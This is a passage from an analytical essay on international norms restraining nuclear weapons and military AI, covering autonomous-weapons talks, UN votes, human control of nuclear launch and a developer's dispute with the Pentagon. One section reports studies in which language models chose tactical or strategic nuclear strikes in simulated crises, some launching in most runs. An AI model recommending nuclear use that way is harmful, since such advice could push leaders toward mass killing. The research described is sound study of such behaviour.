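The table omits the number of warheads because it is a poor sign of how strong the norm against using them is. In 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads, several times as many as today, yet the norm was at least as strong then as it is now.

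Rebukes from other governments are probably the most informative sign, because they can stop well before anyone uses a weapon and can now be compared with those of 2022. When Putin loosened Russia's nuclear doctrine in November 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry asked all parties to remain calm and show restraint, a milder response than Xi's two years before. This may mean that China had grown used to Russian threats, or only that a change of doctrine alarmed it less than a threat made while the Russian army was retreating. If Russia again threatened nuclear use during a military defeat and neither China nor India objected, that would rule out the second explanation.

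## Efforts to set rules for autonomous weapons

The norm against using nuclear weapons took shape only after Hiroshima, but campaigners against autonomous weapons want to establish a rule before armies use them widely. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its user decides where and when to switch it on. Software then compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, such as the outline of a tank, and the weapon attacks when the two match. The user may therefore not know exactly what it will hit.

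In 1995 members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites that ban in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as evidence that early rules work. But the precedent is not very close, because armies could easily do without blinding lasers, whereas almost any drone, ship or missile might be more effective with some autonomy.

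### What each side wants

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began its campaign in 2013. Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, co-founded it. The coalition wants a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced to the debate, also in 2013. Roughly, it means that the person using a weapon should understand how it will behave, know enough about the target and its surroundings, and have time to make and change a decision, rather than approve whatever a screen suggests.

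The phrase "meaningful human control" has caught on partly because governments can interpret it differently, as Krook and True would expect. The United States avoids it. Since 2012 Pentagon policy has instead required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials can exercise that judgment when they design a weapon or plan a mission, without anyone approving each shot.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons, those whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people. It says it does not seek to ban the rest, but it would limit their types of target and the area, duration and scale of their use. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles, for example, could still be allowed. The ICRC's objection to targeting people is moral as well as practical. An ICRC expert quoted in Jurist's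 *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has asked for much the same prohibitions, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States argues international law already provides a framework for these weapons and prefers guidelines to binding rules. Russia also contends that existing law covers them. Russia argued in a 2024 paper, cited by Jurist, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

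China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" systems, described as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as the list seems to require, few armies would want one, and China could support the ban without giving anything up. The legal definition of a mercenary has the same weakness because a person must meet all six of its conditions.

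All three powers say they accept noncombatant immunity, so the dispute is partly about how an old norm applies to new machines. But many campaigners also want a new norm, under which a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. American officials have argued that autonomy could reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more accurate. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated wars of recent years have brought widespread devastation and no better results for civilians. That is a fair reason to be wary of sellers' claims, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the devastation may reflect what commanders chose to attack more than how accurate their weapons were. The objection in principle to machines killing people doesn't depend on whether autonomy reduces civilian deaths, but people who object only because the machines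 are unreliable may change sides as the machines improve.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

CCW members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts two years later. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven principles, which mostly restated that the laws of war apply and that humans remain responsible for what weapons do. At the treaty's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the ICRC (2021) urged governments to work towards binding rules, but the conference did not start negotiations. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), the experts had outlined non-binding prohibitions and limits by May 2023.

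Later that year the members asked the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, called for specific bans and restrictions by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the risks had intensified (Al-Monitor, 2026). In September the experts adopted a report that, according to campaigners, the United States and Russia had weakened.

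When the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, proposed two years for the negotiations. The United States suggested five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding beforehand whether it would be binding, a campaigner told The Straits Times.

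By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government that is open to a treaty may still prefer something weaker. According to Edwards, the campaign counts 130 states in favour worldwide and about a dozen against. Both totals are far above the third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip, but the opponents include several of what they call critical states, those without which the norm's goal is compromised.

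Any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a text, so agreement is hard to reach even without determined opponents. If each member independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28 percent (0.99^128). Drafters respond by removing anything a member might reject.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the talks almost hour by hour. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so the tone is partisan, but the detail is useful. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to define. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text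 still included a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

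The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the outcome could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said the conference had put off dealing with the problem.

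Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, though this is truer of Russia. The United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding result, but the conference allowed two years and left a binding protocol possible. The outcome is closest to what Britain, France and Germany had proposed, and goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the drafting will again need consensus, so any opponent can still veto the contents or the legal form.

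Some campaigners had given up on the forum before the conference ended. On the last day, Løvold told The Straits Times that the draft seemed designed to keep the talks trapped in a "dysfunctional consensus process for years to come" (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). The obvious alternative is to write a treaty elsewhere without the unwilling states, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who belonged to the group of seven that wanted a treaty, argued for compromise, saying that leaving without an agreement would be terrible for the world.

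### Votes at the General Assembly

States can also express a view through the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a resolution by majority vote. Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The Assembly's disarmament committee votes in early November and the full Assembly in December. The figures give votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia |
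|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against |

The ICRC (2024) took the 2023 committee vote as a sign of momentum towards binding rules, noting that 43 states had joined Austria in sponsoring the text. Since then, the number of votes in favour has fallen by eight in the committee and risen by twelve in the full Assembly, largely because of changes in how many delegations turned up. The share of votes cast in favour stayed between 90 and 93 percent in all six votes.

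The change in the American position was more important. By 2025, the resolutions had become somewhat more demanding and the Trump administration had replaced Biden's. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, while the 2025 one looked ahead to negotiations. China abstained in 2023. India voted against the resolution that year and abstained in 2024. A separate resolution on military AI in general, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed.

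Governments risk very little by voting for these resolutions, which create no obligations. Many of the states that support them also have no autonomous weapons programme to restrain. The votes are decent evidence that most governments think some rule should exist, but they are a poor guide to the terms those governments would accept.

### Summits and a declaration

Two other efforts try to draw in the military powers by asking less of them. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce voluntary texts. The summits cover every military use of AI, including logistics and intelligence as well as weapons.

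| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 at the summit | Yes | No |
| REAIM pathways document, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | No | No |
| US-led political declaration, final version November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |

The organisers did not invite Russia to the first summit, and Israel attended but did not sign. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their rivals do.

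The fall from about sixty endorsements to thirty-five looks like a cascade in reverse, but the texts also became more concrete each time, so some governments that liked the general idea may have objected to the details. Losing the United States probably matters more than the drop in the total, because the summits' main attraction was that they included countries that refused a treaty.

The American declaration dates from the same month as the first summit. It lists practices that its endorsers say they will follow, such as having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, training operators, testing systems thoroughly and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version omitted this. Britain, France, Germany and Japan endorsed the declaration, but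 Russia, China and India did not.

The declaration does not prohibit any weapons. Its supporters can reasonably argue that good testing prevents more accidents than a treaty that no arms-producing country joins. Its critics suspect that it gives governments a way to deflect campaigners' calls for a treaty, and American opposition to binding rules at the Geneva talks gives some support to that suspicion. Officials may have wanted both to prevent accidents and to deflect those calls.

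### Norms that nobody negotiates

The texts diplomats negotiate may matter less than they appear to. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that scholars look for norms mostly in public debate, but that norms can also form in practice, as engineers design weapons, officers write procedures and crews learn to use them. These choices determine what a human operator has to do. If many armed forces settle on the same role for the operator, that role becomes normal, even if no government has ever defended it.

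Their main case is air defence. A missile flying just above the sea may give a ship's crew less than a minute's warning, and several missiles at once can overwhelm any crew. Navies therefore automated these defences decades ago. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, with a sailor supervising. Many countries now own systems with similar automatic modes.

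Bode and Huelss argue that automation gradually changed the operator's task from finding and judging targets to supervising a machine that does so. Operators still have formal authority, but they often lack the time or information to exercise it properly, or do not understand how the system reaches its conclusions. People come to regard this reduced role as sufficient human control, and it becomes the starting point for the next generation of weapons. Bode and Tom Watts (2021) make this point in the title of a related study, *Meaning-less Human Control*.

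On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. A person approved the shot, so a rule requiring only human approval would not have prevented it.

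More human involvement does not always protect civilians. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. This case is a problem for anyone who values human control only because it prevents mistakes.

### Is it a norm or a habit?

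Bode and Huelss use "norm" loosely enough that it might also cover NATO's choice of rifle cartridge. Under Jurkovich's test, the reduced human role would count as a norm only if people were blamed for departing from it. Officers might criticise a crew that insisted on checking every radar contact while missiles approached. Outsiders might instead criticise a commander who let an air defence system fire with nobody watching. The first kind of blame is plausible inside a navy, but it is hard for researchers to observe because it happens in training rather than in speeches.

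Some of the practice has, however, become written rules. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, but exempted supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2023 revision kept that exemption. Officials thus treated what air defence crews already did as a standard of acceptable use. The exemption does not cover systems that select people as targets.

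The public debate also supports Bode and Huelss's claim that practice sets the baseline before diplomats start negotiating. The Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons that attack certain objects, in a confined area and for a limited time, which closely resembles how navies use guns like the Phalanx. Even the critics have built existing practice into their idea of what is acceptable. This may be sensible, since few navies would accept a treaty that outlawed every warship's missile defences.

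Many governments are asking for more human control over weapons, which suggests that decades of automated air defence have not settled how much control is enough. Practice also does not always lower the standard. After the Patriot accidents of 2003, which included the shooting down of an American jet, a Pentagon advisory board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Accidents can make people aware of a standard that had never been stated, and they can then reject it.

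### What armies do in current wars

The war in Ukraine is a harder test of Bode and Huelss's argument because the technology there is changing within months. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers have developed software that keeps a drone on course for the last few hundred metres after the pilot has chosen a target. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. With modest changes, the same software could look for a new target if it lost the first.

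How far armies have gone beyond this is uncertain. The Straits Times reports that semi-autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and quotes a campaigner who cites media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but have not been widely deployed. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons are "already a reality". These statements are less contradictory than they sound because the term can be defined in different ways. Autonomous weapons have existed for decades if missile defences count, but they are rare if the term covers only drones that hunt for people by themselves.

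Jamming explains the spread of these drones at least as well as any precedent from air defence. Engineers who lose drones to jamming want better software whether or not a norm exists. The change has also been partly public. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". Bode and Huelss's account better explains details that nobody announces, such as how long a pilot looks at a target before handing over to the software.

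The war in Gaza is the clearest example of reduced human control without an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using a machine to identify terrorists and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

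Suppose a system of this kind proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are mistakes. If the officers reviewing them catch half of the mistakes, the army attacks 50 people it did not mean to attack. If they are rushed and catch only five, it attacks 95. A treaty that covers only weapons that act without human approval would not apply in either case, because a person approved every strike.

The practices that Bode and Huelss describe could do the most damage to the rule diplomats are drafting if governments agree that a person must always decide, while their armies reduce the decision to a few seconds. Human rights groups and UN officials condemned Israel's reported use of Lavender, so they hold a stricter standard. But few governments made the length of human review a diplomatic issue, and most criticism of Israel concerned the number of civilians it killed.

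## Whether military AI meets the conditions for a lasting norm

Military AI does worse than nuclear weapons or gas on almost all of the seven conditions that seem to have helped earlier norms last. One of these conditions is detection. Seismometers around the world register a nuclear explosion, and chemists can find traces of sarin weeks after an attack, but someone looking at a bombed house in Gaza cannot tell whether an analyst studied the target for an hour or approved a computer's suggestion in 20 seconds.

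| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Gas | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest in restraint | Strong between states that can destroy each other | Fairly strong, since most armies had little use for it | Strong for a few uses, weak for most |
| Detectable violations | Immediate | Possible but slow | Very hard |
| Willingness to punish | Untested since 1945 | Uneven | Little sign of it |
| Support from critical states | All nine nuclear states have held back since 1945 | Nearly all have joined the ban | The United States and Russia oppose binding rules |
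| Precision | High | High | Low |
| Stable technology | Fairly | Fairly | No |
| Visible horror | Very strong | Strong | Weak |

### Interests, detection and punishment

After the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and most armies in the Second World War thought they could fight well enough without gas. Few armies see similar reasons for restraint with AI, which can forecast the demand for spare parts as well as choose targets. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, warns against treating military AI as a single category like nuclear weapons, because a rule that suits one use may make no sense for another. Governments that fear falling behind will also be drawn to an argument she recounts from Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, that the most responsible course may sometimes be not to regulate military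 AI beyond what the law already requires.

Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, trace much of the difficulty to AI being an all-purpose technology. Its inputs are hard to control. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities can make and inspectors can measure. Military AI needs chips, data and programmers, all of which civilian companies also use, and anyone with the finished software can copy it. Military uses are also hard to identify, since similar image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or identify tanks.

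The Chemical Weapons Convention handles the same problem with chlorine by banning its use as a weapon but not the chemical itself. A rule on AI could also ban particular uses, but someone would have to find out how armies were using it. Rosen thinks this is virtually impossible, because a weapon can look the same with or without AI and may switch between the two. In the earlier two-state example, restraint was worthwhile for even a fairly patient government only if a violation had at least a one-in-four chance of being detected each year.

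Sweijs and Romansky are more hopeful. They suggest that AI inspections might borrow from the methods Britain and Norway developed to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon without revealing secrets. But an army can change a drone's software within an hour of the inspectors leaving, much faster than it could rebuild a warhead. It might be more useful to check records of how long operators took over each decision, if armies could be persuaded to keep them honestly and show them to outsiders.

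Punishment requires both detection and a government willing to act. Governments responded to chemical attacks in Syria and England with missile strikes, expulsions and the loss of voting rights. Comparable responses to any army's use of AI are hard to find, perhaps partly because the states best able to punish are developing similar systems themselves.

### Critical states, precision and changing technology

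The United States and Russia are critical states for any rule on military AI, and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA attributes the weak result of the November 2026 talks to opposition from big arms producers like them. The United States had not ratified the early ban on gas when it refrained from using gas in the Second World War, which shows that a critical state can observe a norm before it accepts the treaty. The comparison is limited, however, because improved versions of AI go on sale every few months, which was not true of gas in 1945.

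Panke and Petersohn's findings on precision therefore create a dilemma. A precise rule about today's software may soon be obsolete, while armies can interpret a vague one, such as "meaningful human control", more and more loosely. One option is to write precise rules about things that change slowly. The ban on chemical weapons covered Novichok agents before members listed them by name, because it defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Similarly, a rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch does not become outdated when the software improves.

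### A weapon without its own horror

Touchent (2026) points out in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for things exposed to the atomic bomb. People apply it to surviving pianos, streetcars and trees as well as to human survivors, and English has no equivalent.

A person killed by an autonomous drone dies of the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone, so military AI may never seem horrifying in its own way. Campaigners have to rely on the idea of a machine deciding to kill, which disturbs many people but is hard to show in a picture. The history of gas gives them some hope, because exaggerated predictions of future attacks helped to stigmatise it. An accident that killed many people could have a similar effect, but probably only if a machine had obviously made the decision. The army responsible would have a strong incentive to blame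 an operator.

### Maas's three lessons since 2019

In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear arms control. He argued that institutions built around a norm can slow a weapon's spread, that organised communities of experts can prompt governments to reach agreements, and that complex military systems will produce accidents even when humans are formally in control.

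The record since then gives little support to the claim about institutions. Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI by 2024, but semi-autonomous weapons had still spread to several wars. This is not a fair test, because none of these initiatives is binding, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty came with inspections and controls on nuclear material. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022. These may slow China down, but China never agreed to them, so they are poor evidence for the power of a norm.

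Experts have done somewhat better. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met privately and helped to convince their governments that missile defences could be destabilising. Experts have since supplied much of the language diplomats use about military AI, including "meaningful human control". Unofficial meetings between Americans and Chinese also preceded their governments' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though it is unclear how much the meetings contributed. Experts have not produced a treaty, but Maas claimed only that they could be a catalyst.

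The warning about accidents has held up best. Maas relies on the idea of "normal accidents", failures that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to produce, and concludes that assurances of meaningful human control are largely inadequate. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people. Iranian investigators blamed a misaligned radar, a failure to reach commanders and an operator who fired without permission. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. AI had no known part in either accident, so they support Maas's general point about complex systems more than any claim about AI. They do show that human control is a weak guarantee against accidents, even between two nuclear powers.

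### Human control of nuclear launch

The narrow norm that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons has the best chance of lasting. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) gives the wording of several pledges.

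| States | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | A joint paper of 2022 promises human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the same wording at the Seoul summit on military AI in 2024 |
| China | Xi agreed with Biden in November 2024 on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Russia, India | Have said in some form that humans will stay in control |
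| Israel, North Korea | No known pledge |

The 2022 paper covers the information that reaches a leader, so it could apply to an AI system that warns of an incoming attack. The statement Biden and Xi made in Peru covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the broader wording. American officials had dropped that wording from their own declaration on military AI after talks with allies, saying the subject needed "much more discussion".

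In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by a wide margin. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both had already said that humans would remain in control. They may prefer a promise they can interpret for themselves.

A norm of human control over nuclear launch meets several of the conditions much better than a general rule on military AI. No leader has an obvious reason to hand the power to launch to a machine, and each has reason to fear that a rival's machine will malfunction. People's horror of nuclear weapons also strengthens the norm. Detecting violations is still a serious problem, because no government will let a rival inspect its command system.

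Governments also have some incentive to cheat. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. Deterrence theorists have long argued that a threat works better if nobody can call it off. A government that adopted such a system for this reason would want its enemies to know, so at least this kind of violation would be easy to detect.

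Su and colleagues argue that governments need to specify what degree of control they mean by "human in the loop." The phrase covers both a president who has six minutes to respond to a computer's warning and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Officers who have spent years with a more reliable system may find it harder to doubt its warnings than Petrov did.

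### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

AI could influence a nuclear decision without making it. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but strategists already use such systems for advice. Researchers have therefore begun to put language models, the programs behind chatbots, into simulated crises.

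Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

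At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times, twice because a simulated accident had made their move more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They varied the country and wording in 151 scenarios to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In crises where nuclear force was an option, every model chose it less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. When the models advised North Korea, 31 percent of answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use, compared with about 10 percent when they advised the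 United States.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, with two choices per turn, or about 31 decisions per game. If every decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use at least once (1 − 0.98^31). Repetition could account for up to half of Payne's 95 percent. The rest presumably comes from other differences, such as facing an opponent that also escalates.

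The design of the game may also affect whether AI models escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a simulated crisis in which AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The players found ways out of the crisis until the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, after which nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that the texts used to train the models contribute to escalation. Published writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use the weapons while keeping much of their doubt private. Experts who disagree about why models escalate will find it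 harder to do what Maas hopes of them.

### Whether a machine can share the taboo

Touchent designed the most direct test of moral inhibition. A model advised one of two imaginary countries on the last move of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, the other could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Ruling out retaliation removes one of the main practical reasons for restraint, as does Tannenwald's choice of wars in which the United States had little to fear from retaliation.

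Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Others launched less often in Japanese. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese ones, while Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of English runs and 13 percent of Japanese ones. Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, with 30 runs for each combination.

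| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Instructions in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning made much more difference than the language of the instructions. Japanese reasoning also contained more moral vocabulary, such as "moral cost". In the English runs of the main experiment, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 cases where it used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This suggests that something like the taboo can survive in the texts a model learns from, although the moral words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced the words and the decision together. The results also suggest that whether the taboo affects the model's advice may depend on apparently trivial settings. Telling the model to reason in English, which it was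 already doing, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent.

These studies provide little evidence about what human leaders would do, as Panda and Reddie emphasise, and few of them compare models with people directly. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three older models in an imaginary American-Chinese crisis. The models resembled the experts on many of the 21 possible actions, none of which was nuclear, but were more aggressive in some respects. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to predict how particular people would behave.

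The results still matter for a restraint that rests partly on human inhibition. American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, whereas a model asked for a complete list of options might include a nuclear strike every time. The survey experiments showed that people's choices depend on which options they see and in what order, so such a list could influence a president's choice. The narrow pledge that Biden and Xi made would remain intact, because the president would still decide. Models can also answer inconsistently, which an adviser who consulted one only once would not see. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, the models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent they chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

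Models need not weaken restraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in that study, and a machine does not panic or seek revenge. But a government that relied on its advice would depend on a restraint that can change with the next version. Jensen and colleagues warn that their results hold only for the versions they tested.

### AI developers as norm entrepreneurs

If training and settings influence how restrained a model is, developers have some power over military norms. Sweijs and Romansky distinguish "big N" norms, which governments promote, from "small n" norms, the standards and protocols that other organisations set and that may constrain states in practice. A developer's terms of use could become a "small n" norm.

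In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused it of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. Anthropic sued in March.

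On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. She wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no real basis to believe that the company would sabotage its own model. She called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But the ruling did not make the company's limits binding on anyone else. The Pentagon may still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

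Anthropic behaved like a norm entrepreneur when it publicly defended a standard and accepted a penalty for doing so. Unlike most campaigners, it also controlled something the government wanted. Its motives may have been mixed, since a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, but self-interested support can still strengthen a norm. After the First World War, chemical companies that wanted tariffs exaggerated the dangers of gas and helped to stigmatise it. A stronger objection is that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, and a company's terms are no substitute for a law. Anthropic's defenders can reply that any supplier may refuse a contract, and that a refusal leaves the government free to legislate.

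Competition is the greater weakness, because one company's refusal changes little if another takes the contract. Developers therefore face a version of the free-rider problem, in which each might prefer that the whole industry refuse but gains by being the first to accept. The small number of leading developers should make it easier for them to agree on common limits, though competition law might obstruct an agreement. Even if they agreed, an army could download a freely available model and run it on its own computers without needing a supplier's cooperation.

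The ruling at least reduces the harm a developer might suffer for refusing. But Huamani reported at the end of August that the government was likely to fight the ruling and that a narrower case was still before an appeals court in Washington, so how far the law protects a developer that refuses was not yet settled.
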